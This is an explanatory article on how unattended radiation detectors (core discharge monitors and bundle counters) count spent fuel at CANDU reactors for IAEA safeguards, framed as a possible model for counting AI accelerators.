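# Unattended radiation counters that track nuclear fuel, and their use as a model for counting AI accelerators

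## Why does a CANDU reactor need its fuel counted continuously?

A CANDU reactor is a Canadian-designed nuclear power reactor that burns natural uranium, slows its neutrons with heavy water, and is refueled while it runs. Its fuel comes in short cylinders called bundles, and a single reactor typically discharges dozens of them a week. Each spent bundle contains a little plutonium, which a state could in principle extract for a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, has no inspector at the reactor to watch the bundles come out. It relies on radiation detectors that run unattended for months and record each movement of spent fuel. An inspectorate that wanted to know how many AI accelerators (chips built to train or run AI models) a data center held would face a similar problem counting them as they entered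 and left, and the CANDU detectors are one possible model.

### What the IAEA checks

The IAEA uses safeguards to check a state's own account of its nuclear material. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, each member state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. *IAEA Safeguards* (Hadfield, Cameron and Corcoran, 2000) describes how the system worked at Point Lepreau, a single-reactor CANDU station in New Brunswick. The station records its fuel movements and reports every month to the Canadian regulator, which compiles the state's declarations to the IAEA. Inspectors compare those declarations with the station's records, and the records with data from the IAEA's own instruments. Safeguards work as an early warning, and they deter only through the risk of getting caught, because they don't physically prevent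 anyone from taking fuel.

Inspectors can count and identify a reactor's fuel because it stays in sealed units from the day it arrives, whereas uranium handled as gas or powder has to be weighed and sampled, always with some error. Counting units this way is called item accountancy, and the IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, applies it at facilities where each item remains intact throughout its stay. The IAEA supplements the count with containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, containers and other structures that nobody can get through unnoticed, usually with seals that show whether someone has opened them. Surveillance means watching, either by inspectors or by cameras and other recording devices. Both let inspectors rely on what they established on their last visit, so they don't have to measure everything again.

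The IAEA plans its effort around the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which is spread over many fuel bundles. According to Hadfield and colleagues, the IAEA aimed in 2000 to detect the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium in irradiated fuel within three months, and of a significant quantity of natural uranium within twelve.

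The 2022 glossary still gives the 8 kg figure, but the deadline has become less uniform. The IAEA bases the deadline on conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon if it already had the plants and had rehearsed the process. The estimate for plutonium in irradiated fuel is one to three months, so a well-prepared state might finish before a three-month deadline. For many states, the IAEA now also writes an individual plan with its own targets for the probability and speed of detection. The three-month goal explains how the arrangements at Point Lepreau came about, but it does not necessarily apply unchanged at every CANDU station today.

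The planners considered two kinds of cheating at Point Lepreau. Someone could remove declared bundles, of which irradiated ones would be the most useful. Someone could also put undeclared uranium into the core, let it breed plutonium, and take it out again without the IAEA learning that it existed.

### Refuelling without a shutdown

Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which keep their fuel in a steel vessel under a bolted lid that the operator can lift only after shutting the reactor down. *Operational Transparency* (Whitlock and Trask, 2011), a paper from CANDU designer Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, points out that safeguards for the pressurized-water type depend on this. Nobody could reach the core between planned outages without a shutdown that outsiders would notice.

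A CANDU core is a horizontal tank crossed by several hundred tubes called fuel channels. Point Lepreau has 380 channels and room for 4,560 fuel bundles, according to NB Power's *Nuclear* page, or twelve end to end in each channel. Two fuelling machines lock on to the ends of a channel and exchange its fuel while the reactor keeps producing electricity, so refuelling is hard to notice from outside.

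Nor is there a convenient moment for inspectors to look into the core and count. Hadfield and colleagues note that the design does not allow them to verify the core inventory, as they can at a light-water reactor. They have to work it out by difference:

bundles in the core = bundles there at the start + fresh bundles loaded − spent bundles discharged

A full channel holds twelve bundles, so each fresh bundle pushes an old one out, and the sum at Point Lepreau should stay at 4,560. If a spent bundle left by a route without a counter, the sum would rise to 4,561, one more than the core can hold, and the inspectors would know that something was wrong. But an operator could hide the removal by understating the number of fresh bundles loaded by one, so the calculation depends on honest operator records as well as on the counters.

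### The path of a bundle

The bundles are sturdy and uniform. The kind used at Point Lepreau consists of 37 metal tubes filled with uranium dioxide pellets. It is about 10 cm across and 50 cm long and weighs 24 kg, of which 19.2 kg is uranium. These measurements come from *Nuclear Fuel Waste Projections in Canada* (Reilly, 2024), an inventory for the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which is responsible for the long-term management of the country's spent fuel.

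Fuel bundles arrive in boxes and wait in the fresh-fuel store, where inspectors can reach them. Once a year, inspectors count the boxes and bundles and test a selection with instruments. Station staff then load the fuel through a fresh-fuel port into a fuelling machine. Irradiated fuel should never come back through this port, so the IAEA puts a yes/no monitor there that shows only whether any has passed.

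The two fuelling machines travel to opposite faces of the reactor and attach to the two ends of one channel. One machine pushes fresh bundles in, and irradiated bundles come out at the other end into the second machine. *Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor* (1990), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the IAEA on a test at the Bruce station in Ontario, describes this exchange. (NDA is non-destructive assay, the measurement of nuclear material without taking samples.) At Bruce each push moves two bundles. At a reactor of Point Lepreau's type, a visit commonly replaces eight of the channel's twelve bundles, and the other four shift towards the far end and stay until the next visit. The core discharge monitor sits near the reactor face, where its neutron and gamma detectors register each push.

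The spent bundles are intensely radioactive, and they stay inside the discharge machine until it reaches the storage area. At Bruce, the machines ride on trolleys through a tunnel that links several reactors to a common store. During the 1987 test there, some bundles spent about five hours in the machine before they went into the storage port.

That port leads to the storage bay, a pool of water, and the bundle counter monitors the entrance. The counter's gamma detectors count the bundles and record which way they are moving, even when two pass together, according to the IAEA's 2011 guide *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*. Where a station has both instruments, they register the same fuel at the core and again at the bay, so inspectors can compare the two records.

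Bundles stay under water for seven to ten years, according to NB Power's *Waste management* page. Cameras overlook the bay, and Whitlock and Trask's plan of a typical station shows the spent fuel stacked in frames under seal. The operator then packs the bundles into baskets and moves them to dry storage, which at Point Lepreau is a group of concrete silos about a mile away. Once the operator closes a silo and inspectors put two seals on it, the IAEA regards the fuel as difficult to reach and doesn't monitor it continuously with cameras.

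### How many bundles a week

The Los Alamos and IAEA paper gives a flow of 55 to 65 bundles a week from one reactor, without a derivation. That is too low for a reactor the size of Point Lepreau, as we can show from the reactor's heat output and the heat each bundle produces before it is removed. The *Point Lepreau* entry in the IAEA's reactor database lists a thermal capacity of 2,180 MW, of which 660 MW leaves the station as electricity. According to Reilly, each kilogram of uranium typically produces 200 megawatt-hours of heat, a figure called its burnup.

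- Heat from one bundle: 19.2 kg × 200 MWh/kg = 3,840 MWh
- Heat from the reactor in a week at full power: 2,180 MW × 168 h = 366,240 MWh
- Bundles used in that week: 366,240 ÷ 3,840 ≈ 95

Reilly's inventory also lists each Canadian station's typical annual discharge. Point Lepreau's is 4,800 bundles, or 92 a week, which is close to the calculated figure. The same list shows where a range of 55 to 65 would fit.

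| Station | Reactors included | Net electric output of each (MW) | Bundles a year, all reactors | Bundles a week, per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickering A | 2 | 515 | 5,950 | 57 |
| Pickering B | 4 | 516 | 13,700 | 66 |
| Point Lepreau | 1 | 660 | 4,800 | 92 |
| Bruce A | 4 | 750 | 21,700 | 104 |
| Darlington | 4 | 881 | 22,600 | 108 |
| Bruce B | 4 | 795–822 | 24,600 | 118 |

The old range matches Pickering, whose reactors are the smallest in the table and whose bundles hold slightly more uranium, but not Bruce A, where the 1987 test took place. The range may have come from Pickering, or from reactors that were idle for part of the year, but the paper does not specify.

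The annual figures are planning values that Reilly deliberately sets high, so I checked them against the number of bundles actually in storage. Point Lepreau had accumulated 175,422 bundles by June 2024, about 41 years after it began commercial operation in February 1983. That averages 81 a week, including long stoppages. The reactor has produced only about 70% of the electricity it could have produced in its lifetime, so dividing 81 by 0.7 gives a rate of about 115 a week at full power. This is somewhat too high because the total includes a whole core that the operator unloaded for refurbishment, but it also suggests that many bundles were removed before they reached the nominal burnup. About 100 a week is a reasonable round figure for a reactor of this size.

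The station discharges 92 bundles a week, so about 1,200 enter the bay during a three-month detection period. In a little under a year, it discharges as many bundles as the core holds. A four-reactor station such as Bruce A sends more than 400 a week to storage.

### The labour of seals, cameras and inspections

The established way to safeguard such a flow was to put seals and cameras at strategic points and back them up with random, short-notice inspections. *Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor* gives labour as the reason for seeking an alternative. Someone has to review the pictures, verify the seals and organize the inspections, and a multi-reactor station has many bundles and many routes by which one could be diverted. Each method also suits the task poorly. Seals suit doors that stay shut for months, but fuel moves almost every day. Cameras show a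 fuelling machine passing but not how many bundles are inside it. Short-notice inspections mostly reveal what is happening on the day of the visit.

For years the IAEA had to visit Point Lepreau every month just to change the film in half a dozen cameras, which meant carrying them in and out of radiation areas. A permanently cabled video system eventually made this unnecessary. The original plan was to watch the reactor faces with radiation-hardened cameras inside the reactor vault, but those failed early. In 2000 the station had its bundle counters but was still waiting for core discharge monitors.

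The case for counters should be treated with some caution, because the 1990 paper was written by people proposing an instrument and contains no estimate of the hours it would save. Even with bundle counters in place, Hadfield and colleagues called the system "labour-intensive" for both the station and the IAEA. Inspectors still came every three months to audit the books and service the equipment. Each July, two inspectors and a Canadian safeguards officer spent three or four days checking the whole physical inventory, which also took an equivalent amount of station staff time. Eleven years later, Whitlock and Trask reported large savings from remote monitoring and less frequent inspections, though CANDU reactors still cost the IAEA more than other designs because fuel moves daily and goes to dry storage more often.

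The transfer of fuel to the silos at Point Lepreau better shows how much work unattended instruments save inspectors, because it was done without them. The trip took fuel outside the area covered by the station's cameras and seals, so inspectors had to be present for the entire transfer campaign. They counted the bundles leaving the bay, checked them with gamma detectors, accompanied the transport, and watched the loading at the silos. This kept them at the station for most of the summer and limited the operator's freedom to schedule transfers. By 2011 the IAEA also had an unattended monitor for loading the silos, which used a pair of gamma detectors at different heights in each silo's verification tubes to record the fuel going in.

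## How does a core discharge monitor detect fuel leaving the reactor?

A core discharge monitor detects spent fuel by the radiation the fuel emits in its first minutes outside the core. The monitor has to work in the reactor vault, the shielded room around the core, where radiation levels are high even when no fuel is moving. The reactor runs during refuelling, so its neutrons and gamma rays constantly reach the detectors. Contaminated equipment also emits gamma rays, and their intensity at a detector can vary as machinery moves. The designers at Los Alamos National Laboratory used the unusually energetic gamma rays from newly discharged fuel to distinguish it from this background.

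### An energy threshold

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it leaves two smaller nuclei, called fission products, most of which are radioactive. As they decay, they emit gamma rays, with energies measured in millions of electronvolts (MeV). The fission products that decay fastest tend to emit the most energetic gamma rays. So after a fuel bundle leaves the core, its radiation weakens and the average energy of its gamma rays falls.

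A gamma ray with enough energy can knock a neutron out of an atomic nucleus. Most nuclei hold their neutrons too tightly for the gamma rays from spent fuel to do this. Beryllium and deuterium (the heavy form of hydrogen found in heavy water) are exceptions:

- beryllium-9 + gamma ray above about 1.6 MeV → beryllium-8 + neutron
- deuterium + gamma ray above about 2.2 MeV → ordinary hydrogen + neutron

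Gamma rays below the threshold energy free no neutrons, however many there are, because each one acts on a nucleus by itself. A neutron counter surrounded by beryllium or heavy water therefore responds to energetic gamma rays but not to weaker ones.

The counter inside is a fission chamber, a gas-filled tube lined with a thin layer of uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, heavy fragments pass through the gas and produce a large electrical pulse. A gamma ray produces a far smaller pulse, which the electronics can reject by its size. *Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor* describes fission chambers as virtually immune to high gamma dose rates. Other detectors would have needed very heavy shielding, or electronics that sorted the pulses by energy. The materials were also easy to obtain. Los Alamos had already used beryllium detectors in the clean-up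 of the damaged Three Mile Island reactor, and every CANDU station has heavy water.

### What a freshly discharged bundle emits

The share of a bundle's radiation that clears the threshold can be estimated from *Photon And Neutron Spectra From Spent Fuel Bundles For CANDU 6 Reactors* (Aydogdu and Tsang, 2007), which calculates the output of one bundle 15 minutes after discharge. The bundle had run at an average power of 473 kW for 314 days in a CANDU 6, the type of reactor at Point Lepreau. Adding up the paper's energy groups gives about 95 × 10¹⁵ gamma rays a second, distributed as follows.

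| Gamma-ray energy (MeV) | Gamma rays per second (× 10¹⁵) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 87.4 | 91.9% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.6% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2.1 | 2.2% |
| 2 to 3 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| Above 3 | 0.12 | 0.1% |

The beryllium threshold falls in the third row and the deuterium threshold in the fourth, so between 1.3% and 3.5% of the gamma rays can free a neutron from beryllium, and between 0.1% and 1.3% can free one from deuterium. Even 0.1% is about 10¹⁴ gamma rays a second.

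Spent fuel also emits neutrons directly, but the same bundle emits only about 300,000 a second, mostly from plutonium and curium nuclei that split spontaneously. CANDU fuel builds up little of this neutron-emitting material because it starts as natural uranium and spends a fairly short time in the core. For each of those neutrons, the bundle emits more than four billion gamma rays above 2 MeV. Larson, Halbig and colleagues give this shortage of neutrons as the reason for putting heavy water around the detectors in *Automated Software Analysis of Nuclear Core Discharge Data*, a 1993 Los Alamos report.

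The calculation also helps explain why some pushes give a stronger signal than others. Aydogdu and Tsang repeated it for a bundle that had run at 650 kW and reached the same burnup sooner. Its gamma output was about 1.37 times as high in nearly every energy group, which is the ratio of the two powers. Shortly after discharge, a bundle's gamma output therefore depends mainly on its power just before it left the core. Bundles from the middle of the core, where the power is highest, should give a stronger signal than those from the edges.

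These values are computed for a moment some time after the push. A monitor near the reactor face detects the fuel within seconds, when the fuel contains more short-lived fission products and its gamma rays are even more energetic. The table therefore understates the gamma radiation that reaches the detectors during a push.

### The 1987 trial at Bruce A

The idea of a monitor in the vault came from a feasibility study for an instrument to track reactor power. In that study, an engineering firm in Campbellville, Ontario, reported detecting gamma rays above 7 MeV near the pipes of a reactor's heat exchange system. In the summer of 1987, a team from Los Alamos and the IAEA went to Unit 3 of the Bruce A station to find out whether the radiation from discharged fuel was distinct enough to count pushes. They had no firm estimates of the radiation levels there, and they admitted that it was partly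 luck that their detectors had the right sensitivity.

They put the detectors on the trolley that carried a fuelling machine to and from the reactor. These included two threshold detectors, one beryllium and one deuterium, and two ionization chambers, one bare and one shielded. An ionization chamber is a gas-filled tube in which radiation produces an electric current, so it measures overall intensity without selecting by energy. The chambers provided a check on the threshold detectors, and the team argued that using both kinds would make the system much harder to fool.

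The detectors had to be within 10 m of their electronics, a package called the GRAND (Gamma Ray And Neutron Detector), so the electronics were on the trolley too, inside a 1,365 kg lead shield. Every 10 to 11 seconds, the GRAND completed a reading from one threshold detector and one ionization chamber and sent it over the station's own lines to a laptop in the main control room.

The detectors and electronics ran unattended for five weeks, but somebody must have changed the laptop's floppy disk about once a day, because the system produced about 750 kilobytes of data a day and each disk held 700. This was useful for a trial, because the team could plot the data within two to four hours of collecting a disk and ask the fuel handlers questions before the next refuelling.

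Pushes showed up as sharp peaks in the beryllium and deuterium detectors and in the bare ionization chamber. The team found that the peaks were 3 to 9 times as high as the continuum, the slowly changing level on either side of each peak. The beryllium detector gave about 1,300 counts a second in the vault before any fuel came out, or 13,000 in a ten-second reading. Random variation in such a count is about its square root, 114, which is less than 1%, so a push that triples the reading would be easy to distinguish from noise. If a counter of this kind misses a push, an equipment fault or a mistake in interpreting the record is a more likely cause than random variation.

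The shielded ionization chamber, by contrast, recorded the movements of the machinery around a refuelling but no peaks from the pushes. The detectors evidently responded to different parts of the radiation, so it is worthwhile to have several.

The team also checked that the signals came from fuel. Caesium and cobalt contamination is common in reactor buildings, and a contaminated object moving past a detector would also make the reading rise and fall. Such contamination would not fade noticeably during one refuelling, because caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity and cobalt-60 takes about five. When some fuel stopped on its way out, the team watched the signal decay and separated it into three components, with half-lives of 74.8 minutes, 15.9 minutes and 51.8 seconds. Recently irradiated fuel decays this fast. The signal certainly had components with shorter half-lives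 too, but readings 10 seconds apart could not resolve them.

### One refuelling, peak by peak

*Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor* traces one complete refuelling in the beryllium detector's data. When the trolley enters the vault, the count rate is at its background level of about 1,300 per second. It stays there while the fuelling machines lock on to the first channel and remove its closure plugs, presumably because the discharge machine doesn't yet hold any spent fuel.

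A little over an hour into the record, the first push moves two bundles out of the core and the count rate jumps. A second push follows nine minutes, or about 50 readings, later. Both pushes are in the same channel, near the top of the reactor and about 15 m from the detectors, but the second produces a higher peak. The bundles in the second push had been closer to the middle of the core, where more neutrons strike the fuel and it generates more power.

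The discharge machine is now a source of radiation too. Its magazine, a rotating drum with chambers for fuel and plugs, turns to put the plugs back, and the count rate rises and falls as the two pairs of bundles swing towards and away from the detectors. Whenever the machine stands still, the signal declines smoothly as the fuel decays. The machine then moves to a second channel, removes the plugs there and turns an empty chamber into place, which makes the count rate rise and fall several more times just before the third push.

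The second channel is near the bottom of the reactor, about 11 m from the detectors. If intensity falls with the square of the distance, the same pair of bundles would produce a signal (15 ÷ 11)² ≈ 1.9 times as strong from there as from the first channel. The height of a peak depends on at least the distance and the recent power of the fuel, so height alone is weak evidence of either.

After two pushes from the second channel, the machine moves to a third, where it receives four more. These peaks have small humps on their leading edges because the fuel handlers pull the bundles back slightly and push them again to make sure they are secure. The machine is now full, with eight pairs of bundles, and the level between peaks is much higher than at the start. The work in the vault has taken about four hours.

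A little over five hours into the record, the detectors registered an enormous signal that the team could not at first explain. The team called it the "monolith" and worked out its cause with the station's fuel handlers. The signal rose as the loaded discharge machine came down from the reactor face towards the trolley, where the detectors were. It levelled off halfway up while the machine passed from one lifting device to another, then climbed again as the machine settled on to the trolley. The spent fuel sat only 1 to 3 m from the detectors during the trip to the storage area, where the same steps took place in reverse.

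The unloading was even harder to read. The magazine produces large blocks of signal as it turns. The first push into the storage port appears as a small dome on top of one block, and the second as a slightly bigger bump in the middle of another. The remaining pushes appear as bumps between the blocks. After the last push, the count rate drops to zero because no reactor is nearby to supply a background.

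Counting the tallest peaks in this record would have given the wrong answer. The pushes at the reactor face were easy to recognize, but the biggest signals came from the fuelling machine passing close by. The detectors' location was part of the problem, since detectors fixed near the reactor face would not travel with a loaded machine. The trial still showed that reading such data takes some knowledge of how the station moves its fuel.

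### Where the neutrons came from, and how many pushes went unseen

The team could not establish that all the neutrons they counted had come from their own beryllium and deuterium, because a fission chamber responds to any neutron, including those already in the vault. Before the trial, they had assumed on the advice of IAEA colleagues that a push released very few neutrons into the room, but by the time they published in 1990, they thought this might be wrong.

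There are good reasons to share the doubt. The fuelling machine contains heavy water, and Aydogdu and Tsang note that energetic gamma rays from the spent bundles free neutrons there during refuelling, through the same reaction the detector was meant to use. The 51.8-second component in the Bruce data is also close to the half-life of bromine-87, a fission product that has a half-life of about 56 seconds and sometimes releases a neutron when it decays. A bundle that has just left the core therefore emits many more neutrons than it will 15 minutes later. The match is only suggestive, because other fission products with similar half-lives emit only gamma rays. More recently, van der Ende, Cellucci and colleagues (2021) reported in *Neutron Detection Monitoring Outside Of Containment Of A Power Reactor During Reactor* that neutron detectors outside a power reactor's containment, the thick-walled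 structure that encloses it, had picked up signs of spent fuel moving during refuelling, so some neutrons evidently travel well beyond the fuelling machine.

The peaks appeared when fuel left the core, wherever the neutrons originated. Uncertainty about their origin therefore matters less for counting fuel than for predicting the signal at another reactor or working out what a person would need to imitate or hide it.

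The more serious gap is that *Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor* does not report how many pushes took place in the five weeks, how many the detectors registered, or how many peaks occurred without a push, so readers cannot tell how often the monitor missed a push. The team could in principle have made this comparison, because the fuel handlers gave them accurate information about what they had done and when. The test was also not blind, because the operators helped the people interpreting the data.

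Five weeks would have been too short to demonstrate a very low miss rate anyway. At about 104 bundles a week, the planning figure for a Bruce A reactor, there would have been about 260 pushes, perhaps half of them on the detectors' side of the core. If the detectors had caught all 130, the standard estimate of the upper limit on the miss rate, three divided by the number of trials, would have been 3 ÷ 130, or about 2%. Detectors with a true miss rate of 2% would still catch 130 in a row about one time in fourteen, so a perfect record could not have ruled out a miss rate slightly below 2%.

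The detectors also had limited range. They picked up many but not all of the pushes on the opposite face of the reactor, and those signals were only slightly above background. A monitor that has to account for every push therefore needs detectors on both faces.

### The fixed system at Darlington

Darlington, a four-reactor station in Ontario, was the first to get a permanent core discharge monitor. *Continuous Remote Unattended Monitoring for Safeguards Data Collection Systems* (Klosterbuer, Halbig and colleagues, 1994) dates the first installation, at Unit 2, to November 1988, little more than a year after the Bruce trial. Unit 1 followed in July 1990 and Units 3 and 4 in 1992.

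Each reactor has four detector enclosures inside the containment, two at each face. Cables run through openings in the containment to four GRAND packages nearby, so the electronics no longer have to sit in the vault under a ton of lead. A reading takes 11 seconds. Two computers in a room several hundred feet away collect the data, each from eight GRANDs. A separate "watchdog" processor can reroute a GRAND to the other computer and sends fault messages to the IAEA's regional office. Inspectors pick up the data every 90 days.

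Howell, Eccleston and colleagues (1993), in *Application of Neural Network and Pattern Recognition Software to the Automated Analysis*, describe the contents of an enclosure in more detail. They don't name the reactor, but its four stations, their compass labels and the detectors in them all match Darlington's. Each enclosure holds two fission chambers and two ionization chambers, which supply five channels of data. At the northeast station they are connected like this:

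| Channel | What it measures | Recorded by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission chamber A | First neutron detector | Northeast GRAND | Main push signal |
| Fission chamber B | Second reading of the same detector | Northeast GRAND | Tamper check |
| Fission chamber C | Second neutron detector | Northwest GRAND | Backup |
| Ion chamber 1 | Gamma rays, unshielded | Northeast GRAND | Comparison with the neutron signal |
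| Ion chamber 2 | Gamma rays, shielded | Northeast GRAND | Comparison with the neutron signal |

The designers surrounded the neutron detectors with heavy water instead of beryllium, so the threshold is 2.2 MeV. The drawing of the enclosure also shows a cadmium skin, which would absorb some of the slow neutrons coming from elsewhere in the vault.

Fission chamber C is the exception in the table because its cable goes to the GRAND for the opposite face of the reactor. The northeast station's chamber C connects to the northwest GRAND, and the northwest station's connects to the northeast GRAND. The two southern stations swap connections in the same way. Howell and colleagues explain this as a backup in case a GRAND fails. If the northeast GRAND stops working, chambers A and B at that corner stop providing data, but chamber C still sends its signal through the northwest GRAND.

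Each face has four neutron detectors, each connected to a different GRAND. If one GRAND fails, each face still has three working neutron detectors. Even if three of the four GRANDs fail, one detector on each face would still record, although it might be far from the channel in use and give a weaker signal. This arrangement needs no more detectors or electronics than ordinary wiring, in which the loss of both GRANDs on one side would leave that whole face without a record.

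The crossed cables also turned out to help with matching records. The clocks in the GRANDs are not synchronized, so the same push may have different times in different records. Because each GRAND also receives a signal from the opposite face, Larson and colleagues could find the same push in two records and line them up.

The redundancy is useful because repairs are difficult. Naito and Rundquist, two IAEA officials in charge of equipment, note in their 1992 article *Technological developments and safeguards instrumentation* that the detectors are in an area people cannot normally enter, so the designers meant them to last as long as the reactor. They call the system "fail-safe", meaning that one component can break without stopping the monitoring. The whole system still shares some parts, such as the collecting computers, so the crossed wiring covers only failures in the detectors and GRANDs.

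Channels A and B are two readings of one detector and should agree, so a difference suggests that someone has interfered with a cable or that something has broken. The paired ionization chambers make a false signal harder to produce. Spent fuel gives a certain ratio of neutrons to gamma rays, and of shielded to unshielded readings. To imitate or hide a push, someone would have to match several of these readings at once, at more than one station. No published test appears to have tried this, and the ionization chambers at the time were not ideal for detecting false signals. Howell and colleagues found the chambers' readings erratic because the electronics sampled the current too briefly, so they relied on the steadier neutron channels for their analysis.

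Background radiation from the reactor makes fuel harder to detect, but it is useful in two ways. It rises in proportion to the reactor's power, so the same instruments show whether the reactor is running at the level the operator declares, as the IAEA's 2011 equipment guide points out. A working detector also never reads zero while the reactor is on, so inspectors can tell a dead detector from one that has had no fuel to register.

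When the reactor is off, both that assurance and the main signal weaken. The longest of the three half-lives measured at Bruce was 74.8 minutes, so one day after shutdown that component has gone through 19 half-lives and has fallen by a factor of more than 500,000. Some longer-lived fission products still emit gamma rays above 2.2 MeV, but in much smaller numbers. The ionization chambers have no energy threshold, so they still respond to the fuel's remaining radiation, which is one reason the Bruce team included them. Naito and Rundquist report that the system did detect irradiated fuel leaving a reactor after a long shutdown, but they don't say how long the shutdown was.

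The monitor counts pushes, so inspectors have to infer the number of bundles. Two bundles that leave together produce one peak, and its height can't reliably show whether there were one or two because it varies with power and distance. If a station always moves bundles in pairs, inspectors can double the number of pushes, but the count is harder to work out at other stations. Some CANDU stations use a different technique, called the fuel separator method, and *Core Discharge Monitor Machine Learning Algorithm For Candus With Fuel Separator Method* (Alessandrello, Mingrone and Bertl, 2021) reports that the IAEA's traditional analysis had trouble turning the discharge signal at these stations into a number of bundles.

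## How does a bundle counter count fuel entering the storage bay?

A bundle counter detects spent fuel at the port between the fuelling machine and the storage bay. The reactor's radiation interferes much less there than in the vault, so ordinary gamma detectors are good enough. Inspectors use the counter to keep a running total of the fuel in the bay, so it has to record how many bundles pass through the port and in which direction. This is harder than registering pushes, which is all a core discharge monitor does.

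### What happens at the port

Aydogdu and Tsang describe the transfer at a CANDU 6. The discharge machine locks on to the port and lowers the heavy water inside it to below the opening. A ram then pushes two bundles through the port and on to the ladle of an elevator in the spent-fuel discharge room, beside the reception bay. The bundles cross in air, and nozzles at the height of the port can spray them with water if the elevator fails. Each port has its own bundle counter in the discharge room, close to the opening.

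Gamma rays are the obvious thing to detect at the port because a newly discharged bundle's gamma dose rate is far higher than its neutron dose rate. Aydogdu and Tsang calculate a gamma dose rate of about 96,000 sieverts an hour at the surface of an average bundle 15 minutes after discharge. If we treat the bundle as a line 50 cm long, the rate a metre away is about 1,000 sieverts an hour, enough to give a person a lethal dose in less than half a minute. The neutron dose rate at the surface is about 270 million times smaller than the gamma rate there, and the extra neutrons from the fuelling machine's heavy water become negligible once the bundles are in air.

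The counters use Geiger tubes, which are filled with gas and held at a high voltage so that a single gamma ray can set off an electrical discharge. Each discharge produces a pulse of the same size, whatever the energy of the gamma ray. That would be a serious drawback in the reactor vault, but it matters little at the port.

Too much radiation is a bigger problem than too little. A Geiger tube typically needs about a ten-thousandth of a second to recover from each pulse, so an unshielded tube next to spent fuel fresh from the reactor would be overwhelmed. The fuelling machine is also right beside the storage port, and in the Bruce A trial, radiation from the bundles waiting inside it nearly hid the pushes into the port. To register only the fuel in the port, a detector needs heavy shielding with a narrow opening towards the fuel's path. Aydogdu and Tsang suggest that their calculation method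 could help engineers modify the counters' shielding.

### From a prototype to standard equipment

An early version came from Sandia Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *An Irradiated Fuel Bundle Counter* (Campbell and Todd, 1975) described a prototype for counting the fuel that left a reactor refuelled under power. The prototype ran unattended, processed and displayed its own data, and had security measures to protect the data. *Surveillance and Containment Instrumentation International Safeguards* (Ney and Campbell, 1977) presented the counter as one of three tamper-indicating devices for containment and surveillance, along with a secure camera and a self-monitoring seal.

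According to *Objectives and Techniques of an Advanced Safeguards System for the Candu Reactor* (Smith and Head, 1981), the IAEA lacked the resources in the 1970s to develop safeguards for some kinds of nuclear facility. In 1975 Canada began to provide staff and research for safeguarding CANDU reactors, and it and the IAEA agreed on a scheme based on unattended instruments. By 1977 the IAEA was showing a panel about the bundle counter at its annual General Conference. The IAEA Bulletin that pictured the panel also described reactors as among the easiest facilities to safeguard, so the CANDU was something of an exception.

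There may also have been a commercial or political motive. Nuclear Heritage's *Model of Safeguards bundle counter and seal*, a catalogue entry for a museum object, says that "American interests" had tried to claim that nobody could safeguard a reactor refuelled while running. The Canadian regulator got money to develop a system and hired Atomic Energy of Canada Limited to do the technical work. Victor Allen designed the bundle counter and Andrew Stirling directed the technical program. The entry dates the American attempts to the early 1980s, too late to explain a project that began in 1975, and it gives only the Canadian side of the dispute.

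Allen and Stirling had a prototype bundle counter for the 600 MW CANDU by 1979. *Performance of a Prototype Spent Fuel Bundle Counter* (Allen and Stirling, 1979) explains that the IAEA would use such counters to establish how much irradiated fuel was in the bay. This made the counter part of accounting as well as surveillance. A camera that misses a few frames may still show that nothing unusual happened, but if the counter misses a bundle, the running total stays wrong until someone finds and corrects the error.

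### How the order of the signals gives the direction

Allen and Stirling's counter had four Geiger tubes at carefully chosen positions, and a microprocessor decoded their signals. The principle is easiest to see with two detectors, A on the reactor side and B on the bay side. A bundle entering the bay reaches A first, and a bundle leaving it reaches B first. If the detectors are closer together than the length of a bundle, both respond at once for a moment as it passes. The sequence for an entering bundle is then A alone, A and B together, B alone, and neither.

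The overlap lets the counter follow a bundle that changes direction. If a bundle triggers both detectors and then goes back, the sequence is A, both, A, neither. Because B never responds alone, the bundle can't have passed through, and the total should stay the same. A counter that added one whenever A and B had both responded would wrongly count this bundle.

Two detectors cannot distinguish one bundle from two moving end to end, because both trigger the detectors in the same sequence. Two bundles would keep the detectors on for longer, but so would a single bundle if the ram slowed or stopped. With more detectors, the counter can measure the length of the fuel without knowing its speed.

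The following example shows how four detectors could do this. Its spacing and rules are invented and are not those of the Canadian counter. Detectors A, B, C and D stand 25 cm apart along the fuel's path, with A nearest the reactor, so A and D are 75 cm apart. A bundle is about 50 cm long and a pair about 100 cm. Each detector is on while fuel is directly in front of it.

| Movement | Detectors that are on, in order | Change in the bay's total |
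|---|---|---|
| One bundle goes in | A, AB, BC, CD, D, none | +1 |
| One bundle comes back | D, CD, BC, AB, A, none | −1 |
| A pair goes in together | A, AB, ABC, ABCD, BCD, CD, D, none | +2 |
| A bundle goes partway in, then retreats | A, AB, A, none | 0 |

All four detectors are on at once only when the fuel is longer than 75 cm, so this state identifies a pair. The decoder would confuse the two only if a single bundle appeared 25 cm (50%) longer than it is, or a pair 25 cm (25%) shorter. This margin is useful because a real detector doesn't switch on and off exactly at the ends of the fuel. Some gamma rays arrive at an angle or scatter off nearby metal, which makes the fuel seem longer.

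The sequence is the same at any speed. If the elevator jams and a pair stops in front of the detectors, the detectors stay on but the total doesn't change until the fuel moves clear. With four detectors, the decoder can also catch some faults. If B fails, a single bundle going in produces A, C, CD, D. Working detectors would never skip from A to C, so the decoder could flag the fault and still determine the direction from the other three.

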